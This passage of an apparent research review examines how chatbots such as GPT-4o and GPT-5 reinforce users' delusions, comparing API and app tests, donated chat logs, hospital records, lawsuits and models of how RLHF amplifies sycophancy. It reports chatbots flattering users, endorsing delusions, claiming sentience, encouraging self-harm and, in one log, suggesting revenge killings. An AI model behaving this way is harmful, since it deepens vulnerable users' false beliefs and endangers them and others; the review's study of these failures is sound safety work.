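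The content of the history may also matter. Lee's delusion escalates steadily, so his illness becomes more obvious as the transcript goes on. A real user's earlier messages might be about work or dinner, which would make the history longer without adding any reason for concern. Alternatively, GPT-5.4 may be worse than GPT-5.2 in this respect. Giving GPT-5.4 Lee's transcript would help to decide between these explanations.

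The studies simulated different kinds of users, which affects how far each result applies. The three kinds of delusion in Aquilina and colleagues' study concern sentient AI, emotional dependence on AI and spiritual revelation. None involves persecution, so a low score in that study is weak evidence of how a model would respond to the streetlight user. SIM-VAIL's psychosis profile is closer to that user. *Vulnerability-Amplifying Interaction Loops*, the SIM-VAIL preprint, gives the example of a user who thinks the neighbours are spying on them. But SIM-VAIL's simulated users were trying to make the chatbot fail, which raises the scores above what an ordinary user would produce. The Grok models did badly with invented, adversarial and real users, so their results are unlikely to depend on any particular persona.

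Differences in scoring explain most of the remaining disagreement between the studies. Moore and colleagues' 36.7% for GPT-4o is compatible with Transluce's higher figures because it is a share of replies, whereas Transluce's are shares of conversations. GPT-5 was the second-safest of nine chatbots in SIM-VAIL but did poorly in Shen and colleagues' study, where the model saw only one message and even a partly appropriate reply counted as a shortcoming. GPT-5.2 was also least careful when it had only one message, so it may give a worse answer to someone who opens a new chat to ask about a flickering streetlight than to someone who has been describing such signals for an hour.

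## Tests through the consumer apps

Most of these experiments tested the models through the API, but most people use an app. The app can change a conversation at several points, and studies comparing the two differ on how much this matters.

### What happens to a message in an app

If the streetlight user types a message into ChatGPT, the app puts its own hidden instructions before the conversation. With memory on, it may also add details from earlier chats, such as the lost job and the suspicions about the former employer. It may then choose which model replies. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) describes a router, announced by OpenAI in 2025, that can pass a sensitive conversation from GPT-4o to GPT-5 or to a reasoning model (one that works through a problem before replying). The paper reports no indication that this router operates when someone queries GPT-4o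 through the API. Filters may also block a message or a reply, and classifiers (programs that sort messages into categories) can trigger a banner. Anthropic told Axios that it uses classifiers to recognise signs of crisis and offer support during the conversation.

Some of these additions could make a reply worse. Memory might show that the user has bipolar disorder, or it might contain three weeks of "evidence" against the employer. Web search, which *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) treats as part of the interface, could return a page about faulty wiring or a forum for people who think someone is following them. The app and the API may also run slightly different models, because a developer can train the two versions differently or compress one to save computing power.

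Outsiders can't easily rebuild an app from the API. For *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026), Wang, Baumann and colleagues sent identical prompts to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini through both the apps and the APIs, within seconds of each other so that an update could not explain a difference. Across nine benchmarks, accuracy averaged 3.4 percentage points higher through the API. For ChatGPT, the gap was about as large as the one between GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4. They then added publicly circulated copies of the apps' hidden instructions to their API requests and varied the settings, but neither reliably closed the gap. Six of the nine benchmarks test general knowledge and reasoning, so the 3.4-point gap is a poor guide to how the apps handle delusions. The failure to reproduce the apps is more relevant here, because it means researchers have to test an app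 directly to learn how it behaves.

### Transluce's comparison and the resource banners

Transluce tested the models through their consumer apps, with access from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. It found that, apart from resource banners, models were not generally safer in the apps than through the API.

This makes the API results for the newest models more useful. If the apps had prevented most failures, the rates of 2% to 36% would have greatly overstated how often people encounter them in practice. However, "not generally safer" describes the overall pattern, so one company's app could still do better on a particular behaviour, and some apps could be worse.

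A resource banner can show the right telephone number even when the model's reply omits it. But the banner doesn't change the reply, so a user could see a crisis line at the top of the screen and instructions for logging the flickers underneath.

Banners probably also help people with delusions less often than they help people with suicidal thoughts, because a classifier can recognise suicidal messages more easily. Even if a banner appears, someone who believes that a former employer is watching them may see no reason to call a suicide line.

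### Questions about suicide

A RAND-led study, *Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps* (Cantor, Huang and colleagues, 2026), found a much larger difference between apps and the API. In March 2026, the researchers put the 30 questions from McBain's 2025 study to ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and Llama. They asked each model every question 100 times through the API and 100 times through the app, for a total of 30,000 replies. The models answered directly in 77.4% of cases through the API and 62.2% in the apps.

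A direct answer can be appropriate. When someone with suicidal thoughts asks for advice, a direct answer might be to call a crisis line, and refusing to help would be worse. The difference between the API and the apps matters most for questions that clinicians had rated as dangerous to answer. The models gave direct answers to very-high-risk questions 24.8% of the time through the API and 4.6% in the apps. For high-risk questions, the figures were 80.1% and 48.4%.

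Gemini gave direct answers slightly more often in the app (76.7%) than through the API (71.0%). The combined rate for the other four models was lower in the app (58.5%) than through the API (79.0%). It is therefore unsafe to assume that an app always makes a model more cautious.

The apparent conflict with Transluce's results may arise because the two studies tested different things. Cantor and colleagues sent single messages, and the most dangerous of them asked openly for dangerous information, the easiest kind of request for a filter or a hidden instruction to catch. Transluce held whole conversations, and many of the remaining failures looked like ordinary tasks. An app's protections could work well on a question about suicide methods but do almost nothing for a user who wants help with a pattern of flickers. Neither study tested this explanation directly. Cantor's average also includes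 Grok and Llama, while Transluce's special access covered only the other three companies.

### ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5 in the Princeton audit

Kirgis and colleagues, most of them at Princeton, tested delusion reinforcement in the ChatGPT app as well as through the API. They ran 14 opening messages once each with GPT-4o and GPT-5 in both settings, for 56 conversations of 20 turns each. For the app, research assistants pasted the messages into ChatGPT by hand, using ordinary paid accounts.

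Moonshot's Kimi K2 played the user. Of the 14 openers, five suggested mania or psychosis, five were about conspiracy theories, and four covered other subjects such as AI consciousness. In one, the user has slept for two hours, notices that lifts stop at whichever floor they think of, and wants a plan for the day. Kimi K2's instructions were to be trusting and to let the chatbot lead it into delusional thinking, but not to start it. This is a good way to measure what the chatbot contributes, although the streetlight user would already hold the belief at the start.

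Two research assistants and GPT-5 graded every reply, rating the strength of each instance of a behaviour from 1 to 3. The table shows the research assistants' average total per reply, so a score of 6 is equivalent to two full-strength instances per reply.

| Behaviour | GPT-4o, API | GPT-4o, app | GPT-5, API | GPT-5, app |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delusion reinforcement | 6.59 | 3.57 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
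| Escalation | 3.01 | 1.73 | 0.11 | 0.28 |
| Sycophancy | 1.98 | 1.66 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Pushback | 0.06 | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.44 |
| Referral to help | 0.02 | 0.81 | 1.50 | 0.85 |

GPT-4o reinforced delusions a little over half as much in the app as through the API, and it referred users to help 40 times as often. Its sycophancy was about the same in both, which is further evidence that a chatbot can become less likely to accept a delusion without becoming less flattering.

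From GPT-4o to GPT-5, delusion reinforcement fell by a factor of about 6.5 through the API and 3.4 in the ChatGPT app. An evaluator who used only the API would have been right that OpenAI's model had improved, but would have overestimated the change that ChatGPT users saw.

With only 14 conversations per column, the smaller differences are uncertain. The margin of error on the difference between two averages is

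1.96 × √(SE₁² + SE₂²),

where SE is the standard error of each average. For GPT-4o's delusion reinforcement, the standard errors are 0.84 and 0.71, which gives a margin of 2.2 on a difference of 3.0. The app therefore probably did make GPT-4o safer. For GPT-5 the difference is only 0.04, but the margin is 0.9, nearly as large as the scores themselves. The audit can't rule out a sizeable difference between GPT-5 in the app and through the API.

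The grading is also rough. The two assistants' scores for delusion reinforcement correlated at only 0.37. Their notes show that they knew which model they were grading, which could have influenced them. However, grading by GPT-5, whose instructions did not name the model, led to the same main results.

Models with better scores did not always respond sensibly. In one app conversation, GPT-5 repeatedly urged the simulated user to call a crisis line until the user agreed. The user then reported being in an ambulance and later at the hospital, while apparently still typing, and GPT-5 went along with all of it. One assistant wondered whether it was productive for ChatGPT to keep a manic user talking.

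Kirgis and colleagues conclude that the interface makes a dramatic difference, but the large difference they found is for GPT-4o, which Transluce could not test in the app. Their conclusion therefore does not directly contradict Transluce's finding. For GPT-5, the Princeton scores from the two interfaces are close, as Transluce's result would suggest. Transluce's comparison deserves more weight for current products because it is more recent and covers three developers. The Princeton audit has the advantage that its testers used the app as paying customers do, without special arrangements with OpenAI.

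Outside tests usually exclude memory. The Princeton team used temporary chats, and Wang and colleagues turned off personalisation where they could, as did Cantor and colleagues. These settings keep one trial from affecting the next, but they also remove the feature most likely to matter for someone who keeps returning to the same delusion. Kirgis and colleagues suspect that memory contributes to delusion reinforcement, but their audit could not test this.

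### The GPT-4o that people used

Transluce could test the older models only through the API. It acknowledges that its rates of 69% to 82% may therefore be wrong for people who used GPT-4o in ChatGPT or Gemini 2.5 in Google's app.

GPT-4o's rate could be lower in the app than through the API, but probably by much less than the nearly 50% that the Princeton scores might suggest. Transluce counts conversations that contain reinforcement, while Kirgis and colleagues measure how much there is in each reply. An average of 3.57 per reply comes to about 71 points over 20 replies, or at least 24 instances even if every one was at full strength. A conversation with half that amount would still count as a failure in Transluce's figures.

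The audit is also poor evidence of how GPT-4o behaved before the summer of 2025. GPT-4o's advantage in the app was largest early in the conversation and had disappeared after about 15 turns. One assistant described a conversation in which it recommended professional help during the first five turns, then suddenly began escalating around the seventh. In the app, GPT-4o showed more good behaviour than bad in three of the five conversations about mania or psychosis, but in none of the five about conspiracy theories.

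OpenAI's router could explain this pattern if it sent the most obviously ill users to a safer model, in which case some of the replies recorded as GPT-4o's came from GPT-5. Hidden instructions that lost their influence as the conversation grew could also explain the early advantage, and the audit can't distinguish between the two explanations. But OpenAI had not yet released GPT-5 in the spring of 2025, so users then could not have been switched to it. For them, the API rate may be about right or even too low, especially if memory made the problem worse.

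There is even less evidence for Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4, because the Princeton audit covered only OpenAI's models. Gemini's more direct answers in Cantor and colleagues' study came from a later model and concerned suicide, so they don't show whether Google's app would have raised or lowered Gemini 2.5's rate. They are still a reason not to assume that the app would have lowered it.

### Models that change without notice

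A model's behaviour can also change while its name stays the same. Kirgis and colleagues compared their API tests from early October 2025 with Spiral-Bench's run from mid-August, using the same 14 openers and GPT-5 as the judge. In August, GPT-5's chat version showed about ten times as much negative behaviour as positive. By October, positive behaviour outweighed negative.

There is only one set of 14 conversations at each date, but GPT-4o's results stayed roughly the same over those two months. If the judge or the simulated user had changed, GPT-4o's scores would probably have changed too. The most likely explanation is that OpenAI changed the model behind the name "gpt-5-chat-latest", which its documentation describes as pointing to whichever version of GPT-5 ChatGPT currently uses.

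The change may partly explain why GPT-5 Instant helped build Lee's delusion in ChatGPT in September 2025, between the two tests. GPT-5 scored a high 87 on Spiral-Bench despite the bad August result, possibly because the score belongs to the separate GPT-5 model that OpenAI offers most business customers through the API.

Some versions last only a few days. OpenAI withdrew its overly sycophantic April 2025 update to GPT-4o after about a week. Tests in March and May could both have missed it, even though millions of people used it.

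Any ranking of chatbots therefore applies only to the dates of the tests. A company can fix a problem before the results are published or introduce one soon after. Large differences are more likely to last than small ones, but GPT-5's reversal shows that even a large difference can disappear within two months. A model at 5% in Transluce's evaluation could easily do worse than one at 10% after an update to either.

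Researchers can avoid part of this problem by using API versions with a fixed date in their names, such as the "gpt-5.4-2026-03-05" that Wang and colleagues tested. Others can then repeat the test on what should be the same model. But the app may run a different version by then, so a repeatable result can still be out of date for users.

The alternative is to repeat the app tests regularly. Wang and colleagues released a tool that sends prompts through the chatbots' websites, and they sent at most 150 prompts every three hours to stay within the companies' limits. At that pace, 650 conversations with ten user messages each would take about five and a half days. The tool would need some changes, since their tests opened a new chat for every prompt, but an outside team could run Transluce's published users through one app every month.

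## Records of real users, patients and lawsuits

Evidence of actual harm has to come from real users rather than simulated ones, through donated chat logs, company statistics, hospital records and lawsuits. These records leave little doubt that GPT-4o endorsed real people's delusions, but they don't yet show whether harm has fallen since.

### Chat logs from 19 people

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analysed the chats of 19 people who, by their own or their family's account, were psychologically harmed by using a chatbot. (Jared Moore also led DelusionEval.) The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. Half of the conversations have 14 messages or fewer, but the longest has 5,067.

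Nine of the 19 people developed pseudoscientific theories, such as a method of faster-than-light travel, and AI sentience is a major topic in nine of the logs. Three people felt that someone was watching them, like the streetlight user. One person first asked for career advice and ended up planning a wedding with a character the chatbot was playing. Another, who believed that AI was sentient and that OpenAI was committing genocide, died by suicide while messaging the chatbot.

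The researchers read samples of every log and chose 28 behaviours to track. Gemini 3 Flash then read each message together with the three before it and scored how well it matched each behaviour, from 0 to 10. The researchers counted most behaviours as present at a score of 7 or above, but required at least 9 for those involving self-harm or violence. The rates below are averages of each participant's rate, so the participant with 121,415 messages counts no more than the one with 125.

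| Behaviour | Average rate |
|---|---|
| Chatbot affirms or encourages the user's views | 65.0% of its messages |
| Chatbot ascribes grand significance to the user or their ideas | 37.5% of its messages |
| Chatbot endorses a delusion | 29.4% of its messages |
| Chatbot claims or implies that it is sentient | 21.2% of its messages |
| User endorses a delusion | 15.5% of their messages |

The share of messages endorsing delusions was about twice as high for the chatbots as for the users. The chatbots may have reinforced the delusions, although a long reply also has more room for a delusional sentence than a short question. The 29.4% is far below the 85.4% that DelusionEval found for the original chatbots because it covers all the messages, while DelusionEval's figure covers only passages picked for bad behaviour.

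Gemini reported too many matches. The researchers checked 560 of its decisions by hand and rejected 116 of the 299 matches among them. Some rows in the table are much more reliable than others. The researchers confirmed 13 of the 14 claims of sentience and 9 of the 12 endorsements of delusions, but only 4 of the 13 messages that Gemini labeled as ascribing grand significance.

The logs also include 69 messages in which users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm, all confirmed by two researchers. The chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to help in 56.4% of these cases and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9%. For the 82 messages about violence towards others, it discouraged violence in 16.7% of cases and encouraged it in 33.3%. (One passage of the paper gives 17% for encouragement, possibly a mix-up with the other figure.)

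The figures for encouragement of self-harm and violence are unreliable. The researchers checked 10 messages that Gemini had flagged as facilitating self-harm and 10 it had flagged for violence, and agreed with only 3 in each group. Only two participants sent five or more violent messages. Still, some individual exchanges are alarming. One user believed that an AI company had killed his AI girlfriend and vowed to kill people there. The chatbot suggested that he first try to resurrect her and, if he still wanted revenge, take it with her beside him.

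### Why the logs cannot compare GPT-4o with GPT-5

Where the logs identify the model, GPT-4o accounts for 81.0% of messages and GPT-5 for 11.8%. This does not make GPT-4o seven times as dangerous, because people had far longer to use it. To find out how over-represented GPT-4o is in these logs, one would need to calculate

(81.0 / 11.8) ÷ (GPT-4o's total use / GPT-5's total use).

GPT-4o would not be over-represented if similar people had sent it seven times as many messages as GPT-5 over the same period, but it would be over-represented about sevenfold if they had used both equally. OpenAI could work out the ratio of messages these people sent to the two models, but outsiders can't. GPT-4o had been ChatGPT's main model for more than a year when GPT-5 arrived in August 2025, and the researchers stopped recruiting in January 2026, so people's greater exposure to GPT-4o must explain at least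 part of the difference.

Moore and colleagues consider their GPT-5 data too limited for a comparison, but they found that GPT-5 still showed sycophancy and delusional content. They could not identify which model nearly half of the participants used.

Many participants came from a support group for people harmed by chatbots, and others had already told their stories to journalists. The researchers also left out logs with no evidence of delusions. The sample therefore can't show how common such cases are. It probably also misses people who still believe what the chatbot told them, since they would have no reason to report harm.

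The logs are better evidence of how these conversations unfold. After the user or chatbot expressed romantic interest, the conversation continued on average more than twice as long as it did after other messages at a similar point. Claims of sentience were associated with conversations at least 50% longer. Such messages might keep people talking, or people who are already deeply attached might both talk longer and elicit more of them.

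### What the companies' statistics count

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT users active in a given week show possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* calculated that this was about 560,000 people a week, based on the roughly 800 million weekly users ChatGPT had at the time.

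The estimate of 560,000 people describes what users wrote, not what ChatGPT replied. It includes people the chatbot helped, people it made worse and people it didn't affect. Many would have been ill anyway. The estimate equals 70 in every 100,000 users in a week, while NIMH's estimates for new cases of psychosis range from 15 to 100 per 100,000 people a year. These rates measure different things, but any group of 800 million people will include many with psychosis or mania, whatever software they use.

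Some of the 560,000 are also false alarms. OpenAI compares the problem to testing for a rare disease, where even an accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. Suppose 0.05% of users really showed these signs, and the system caught 80% of them but wrongly flagged 3 in every 10,000 other users. It would flag 0.07% of all users, 0.04% correctly and 0.03% wrongly, so about 240,000 of the 560,000 would be false alarms.

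A single estimate can't show a trend either. If the rate stayed at 0.07% while ChatGPT grew to 900 million users, the number of people would rise to 630,000 without any change in the models. OpenAI did report one change over time, estimating that an update to GPT-5 reduced replies that fell short of the company's own guidelines by 65% in real conversations about severe mental health symptoms. But this compares the update with the August 2025 version of GPT-5, not with GPT-4o, and doesn't show whether fewer people were harmed.

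In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used an automated tool to search 1.5 million conversations with Claude for a broader problem, the potential to leave a user with false beliefs about reality. Two of the four authors work at Anthropic. They rated this potential as severe in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. In some of the worst, Claude endorsed elaborate stories of persecution with words such as "CONFIRMED". A few users appeared to have acted on conspiracy theories that Claude had supported.

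This rate is not directly comparable to OpenAI's, though the two look similar. OpenAI counted users in a week, while Sharma and colleagues counted conversations and included false beliefs that psychiatrists would not call delusions.

Unlike OpenAI, Sharma and colleagues tracked the problem over time, examining conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025 for potential to distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. Moderate or severe cases became more common, particularly after May 2025, the month Anthropic released Claude Opus 4. Sharma and colleagues don't attribute the increase to Opus 4, which later did badly in Transluce's tests, because the kind of people who leave ratings may have changed and users may have come to trust AI more. The data end before any of the 2026 models came out.

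Users gave these conversations more thumbs-up ratings than usual. People may like a reply that misleads them, so fewer complaints would be weak evidence that harm had fallen.

MHUsage, Transluce's dataset on mental health conversations with ChatGPT and Claude, doesn't measure harm either. It contains anonymised patterns, so researchers can't link a reply to what the user did next. It also covers only one period, so it can't show whether users became safer between model generations.

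The share of conversations counted as mental health conversations depends heavily on the definition. epocrates, a reference service for clinicians, describes an analysis of 620,699 public ChatGPT conversations. Only 0.21% met a definition that required an identifiable real person seeking help for a psychological problem. Anthropic's estimate for Claude was 2.9%, according to Moore and colleagues, but it also included conversations about advice and companionship. A company that changed its definition between two reports could easily produce a rise or fall larger than any real change.

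### Patients at Vanderbilt and in Denmark

One advantage of hospital records is that a clinician has examined the person. *Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting*, a 2026 preprint, searched the records of Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee from December 2022 to April 2026 for words such as "ChatGPT" and "AI". It found 73 patients whose primary diagnosis included psychosis and whose notes actually concerned AI.

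Three raters read the notes and judged that 28 of these patients had "AI psychosis". Another 17 had used AI with no apparent effect on their illness, and 28 had delusions about AI but no record of using a chatbot.

Of the 28 patients with "AI psychosis", 17 (61%) were having their first psychotic episode, a significantly larger share than in the other two groups. With 28 patients, the margin of error is about 18 percentage points. Using the four roles that Torous describes, the raters classed the chatbot as an "amplifier" in 18 of the 28 cases, meaning that it had made an existing condition worse. The 61% is therefore not the share of cases that a chatbot caused, because at least seven of the first-episode patients (17 + 18 − 28) must have been unwell before the chatbot made things worse.

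The preprint notes that most of the 28 cases came after the release of GPT-4o in May 2024, but so did about 23 of the study's 40 months. If cases had arrived at a steady rate, about 16 of the 28 would have fallen in that period. ChatGPT also gained users over those years, and psychiatrists who had read about "AI psychosis" probably became more likely to ask about chatbots and record the answer. ChatGPT was the matching keyword for 15 of the 28 patients, which doesn't identify the version they used.

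The study also can't show what happened after GPT-4o, because ChatGPT permanently dropped the model only in February 2026, less than two months before the search period ended. Calculating a rate from the 28 cases would require the total number of patients with psychosis at the hospital, including those nobody asked about AI.

A Danish study searched the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients in the Central Denmark Region, according to PsyPost's *AI and mental health*. Moore and colleagues report that it found 38 patients for whom a chatbot may have played a harmful role, or about one in 1,400 (0.07%). OpenAI's figure is also 0.07%, but the match is a coincidence because OpenAI measured the share of ChatGPT users with possible symptoms. The Danish figure is probably too low, because most clinicians had no routine reason to record chatbot use.

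Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues (2025), in *You're Not Crazy*, describe "Ms. A", a medical professional who began using GPT-4o after 36 hours without sleep while on call. She wanted to find out whether her brother, a software engineer who had died three years earlier, had left behind an AI version of himself. ChatGPT warned that it could never replace him. But it also offered "digital footprints" from his life and told her she wasn't crazy, according to Awesome Capital's *You're Not Crazy* (2025), a blog post that reproduces a news report on the case. A psychiatric hospital admitted her within hours.

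Ms. A had no history of psychosis, so her case is one of the better candidates for psychosis with a chatbot as the catalyst. But she was also badly short of sleep and still thinking about her brother's death. Months later she went back to hospital with new delusions, which had again developed while she was using ChatGPT, this time an upgraded version that she found harder to manipulate. Her relapse shows that a more resistant model doesn't guarantee safety, but it can't show that the newer version was no safer, because someone who has had one episode may have another whatever the chatbot does.

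### Lawsuits over GPT-4o and later models

The lawsuits contain some of the most detailed accounts of harm, but nearly everything in them is an allegation. In November 2025, two legal groups sued OpenAI on behalf of six adults and a teenager. Four of the seven had died by suicide. The Japanese website 誰が何をしたか覚えていよう ("Let's remember who did what") summarises an Associated Press report on the cases. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI released GPT-4o too early, despite internal warnings that it was too sycophantic and psychologically manipulative. Their claims include wrongful death, assisted suicide and negligence. OpenAI called the cases heartbreaking and said it was reviewing the complaints.

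A July 2026 lawsuit is closer to the behaviour that Transluce tested. Carroll (2026), in *Lawsuit says ChatGPT encouraged disabled man's suicide attempt*, reports that a man with bipolar disorder accuses the chatbot of encouraging his manic thinking and behaviour. The article is indexed under GPT-4o. Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* appears to describe the same case. It reports the allegation that ChatGPT drove the man deeper into his delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide.

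By December 2026, Judge Ethan Schulman of the San Francisco Superior Court was overseeing 33 coordinated lawsuits against OpenAI, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). A major question is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service, because products are held to the stricter standards of product liability law. OpenAI argues that it is a service, while the families argue that it is a product whose design puts emotional intimacy ahead of safety.

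One of the 33 cases is particularly relevant to the newer models. A 15-year-old in Lebanon died in April 2026, and his family alleges that ChatGPT romanticised death in conversations with him about Stoic philosophy and helped him schedule social media posts to appear after his death. He reportedly began expressing suicidal thoughts in late March. OpenAI had removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February, so a later model probably wrote those replies. If the court confirms the family's account, the case would be a real example of a failure that Transluce found to be rare in the newest models, and of a chatbot helping a user prepare for death.

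Google also faces lawsuits over users' suicides. Transluce associates Gemini 2.5 with such cases, but this association does not establish that the model caused any of them. According to Moore and colleagues, 42 state attorneys general wrote to chatbot developers in December 2025 to demand safeguards against "sycophantic and delusional outputs".

Eight states, including Arizona, Iowa and West Virginia, announced separate but coordinated suits against OpenAI on 14 October 2026 (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). Many of the claims resemble earlier state claims against Meta over its social media products, so the suits are not mainly about delusions or about one model.

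The growing number of lawsuits doesn't show that chatbots are becoming more dangerous. Families need time to find the conversations and a lawyer, and publicity about one case encourages others to come forward. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents the Lebanese family, announced their suit in October, about six months after the death. Even if all harm had stopped when GPT-4o left ChatGPT, families would probably have kept filing suits over earlier events for the rest of the year.

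### What data would show a change

To tell whether harm has fallen, researchers would need to know how many people used each model, how many of them came to harm, and how many similar people came to harm without using it. They would also have to detect harm the same way throughout. OpenAI warns that its future estimates may not be comparable with earlier ones because its methods keep changing. If it still has the old conversations, it could make the estimates comparable by running the same classifier on samples of old and new ones.

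Moore and colleagues want companies to share anonymised reports of harm, including borderline cases, with independent researchers and public health authorities. If those reports named the model and came with usage figures, researchers could calculate the ratio of reported harm to usage, which is missing from the comparison between GPT-4o and GPT-5.

Medical records could help show whether chatbots cause delusions. UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis* describes a study by UCSF and Stanford that will link patients' chat logs to their treatment records. Psychiatrists could then check whether a patient's delusions appeared before or after the chatbot started agreeing with them. Karthik Sarma, who studies the problem at UCSF and co-wrote the report on Ms. A, calls this a "chicken and egg" question.

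OpenAI also unintentionally created something close to an experiment when it restored GPT-4o only for paying subscribers after the launch of GPT-5. Free users therefore lost the model on a known date and not by choice. Comparing signs of psychosis or mania among free users in the months before and after that date would be more informative than comparing people who picked different models. The result would still need careful interpretation, because OpenAI was changing GPT-5 and other parts of the app during the same months.

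Any such study would have to be very large, because serious harm is rare. Suppose one psychiatric patient in 1,400 has a record of possible harm from a chatbot, as in Denmark, and newer models halve the rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting the drop at the usual significance level, researchers would need about 66,000 patients from before the change and as many from after it. The Danish study had fewer than 54,000 in total.

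## What the developers changed

Delusion reinforcement fell in tests run through the API, which exclude an app's banners and hidden instructions, so changes to the models themselves must explain most of the drop. The developers have described some of these changes, usually in general terms. Knowing how training made the models so agreeable helps in judging whether the changes could have caused the drop.

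### How training amplifies a slight preference

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) steers a chatbot towards answers people prefer. The developer trains a separate reward model to predict which of two replies people will choose, then adjusts the chatbot to produce replies that the reward model scores highly. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) describes an earlier analysis of such choices, which found that people were more likely to prefer replies that matched the user's views.

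The preference doesn't have to be strong. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analysed what happens to it during training. Reward models commonly assume that the chance of a person preferring reply A to reply B depends on the difference between their rewards, *r*(A) and *r*(B):

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*(A) − *r*(B))).

Suppose people compare a reply that agrees with a user's false belief and one that corrects it, and choose the agreeing reply 60% of the time. The agreeing reply then has a higher reward by ln(0.6/0.4) = ln 1.5, or about 0.41. In an idealised version of RLHF, training multiplies the model's original probability of giving each reply by e^(*βr*) and rescales the results to add up to one. Here *β* is how hard the developer optimises for reward. The odds of agreement therefore grow by a factor of 1.5^*β*:

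| Optimisation (*β*) | Model that agreed 50% of the time | 10% | 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 14% | 1.5% |
| 5 | 88% | 46% | 7% |
| 10 | 98% | 87% | 37% |

The raters chose the correction in 40% of comparisons, but at *β* = 5 a model that started out correcting the user 50% of the time does so only 12% of the time. The last column rises more slowly because a model that already corrects the user almost every time gives few agreeing replies for training to reinforce.

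Conversely, if the raters preferred the correction 60% of the time, training at *β* = 5 would reduce agreement from 50% to 12%. Giving raters clearer instructions, or having clinicians choose the replies, could in principle produce a change as large as the one between GPT-4o and the newest models.

Real rewards depend on much more than agreement, which can make the problem harder to spot. Shapira and colleagues show that agreeing replies can become more common even when their average reward is lower than that of corrections, if a few of them have extremely high rewards. A developer who checked only the averages would miss this. In the researchers' computational experiments, reward gaps were common, and training on them changed the models' behaviour in every configuration considered.

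One proposal is to subtract a penalty from the reward for agreement, just large enough to stop training from making the model more sycophantic. In the example, the penalty would be 0.41. The penalty only prevents an increase, so a model that went along with half of all delusions before RLHF would still do so afterwards. To reduce that rate to 2%, a developer would probably have to teach the model what to write instead.

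### How agreement can mislead a perfectly rational user

Agreement can do more damage over a conversation, because it affects what the user writes next. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) modelled this feedback with an imaginary user who always adjusts their confidence exactly as probability theory prescribes.

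The user starts with 50% confidence in each of two claims, one of which is true. In every round they voice one of the claims, with a probability equal to their current confidence in it. The chatbot then looks at two pieces of evidence, each with a 60% chance of pointing to the truth, and mentions one. An impartial chatbot picks at random, while a sycophantic one picks or invents whatever best supports the claim the user just voiced. The chatbot is sycophantic in a share π of its replies, but the user assumes it is always impartial.

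Each reply changes the user's odds by a factor of 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. Chandra and colleagues call 99% confidence in the false claim, or odds of 99 to 1, a catastrophic delusional spiral. An undecided user reaches that level after receiving 12 more replies for the claim than against it (1.5¹² ≈ 130). Ten supporting replies in a row would bring them only to 98.3%. Transluce's conversations average about ten replies, so most would be too short for this imaginary user to reach 99%.

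Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each value of π. Spirals were very rare with an impartial chatbot but significantly more common even at π = 0.1. At π = 1, half the simulated users spiralled into the false belief. The researchers cite an estimate that π is 50% to 70% in leading models.

They also tested a chatbot that selects evidence but never invents it. Spirals became less common but still occurred. When the user voices the false claim, an impartial chatbot supports it 40% of the time, so the evidence tends to correct the user. A sycophantic chatbot limited to true evidence can support the claim whenever at least one of the two pieces of evidence does, which happens 64% of the time (1 − 0.6²). It might truthfully tell the streetlight user every night that the light flickered again, but never mention that the whole street has the same fault.

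Warning users helped more, but simulated users who knew that the chatbot might be sycophantic, and tried to work out how much, still spiralled significantly more often than the impartial baseline when π was between 0.1 and 0.5. Above 0.5, they noticed the flattery and stopped trusting the chatbot. In this model, a developer who reduced sycophancy from 90% to 50% of replies would leave well-informed users worse off, because they would trust a chatbot that still misled them. The researchers mention two real users who kept spiralling even though they suspected their chatbots of sycophancy. One was Eugene Torres, an accountant who came to believe that he was trapped in a false universe.

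The model shows that sycophancy can entrench a false belief even when the user reasons correctly. It doesn't describe psychosis, because its imaginary user starts undecided, sleeps well and gives up a belief when the evidence turns against it, unlike most people with a delusion. Chandra and colleagues argue that real users may be more vulnerable than this ideal one. Some may also be less vulnerable, because they ask a friend or lose interest long before the hundredth round.

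Chatbot features other than sycophancy may also matter. *New Paper Proposes What Really Causes AI Psychosis* (Dupré, 2026) reports on psychiatrists who describe an "amplification spiral" of three features: the chatbot mirrors the user's way of speaking, personalises its replies and avoids contradiction. Training a model to disagree would directly address only the last of these. A chatbot could still describe the streetlight in the user's vocabulary, with details from their life, which might make even a cautious reply sound as if it came from someone who was part of the delusion.

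### OpenAI's updates to GPT-4o and GPT-5

OpenAI's explanation for the GPT-4o update it withdrew in April 2025 fits the theory well. As Shapira and colleagues summarise it, training had put too much weight on short-term preference signals. A thumbs-up, for example, records whether someone liked a reply at the time, not whether it was good for them a month later. The thumbs-up ratings that Sharma and colleagues examined also support the theory.

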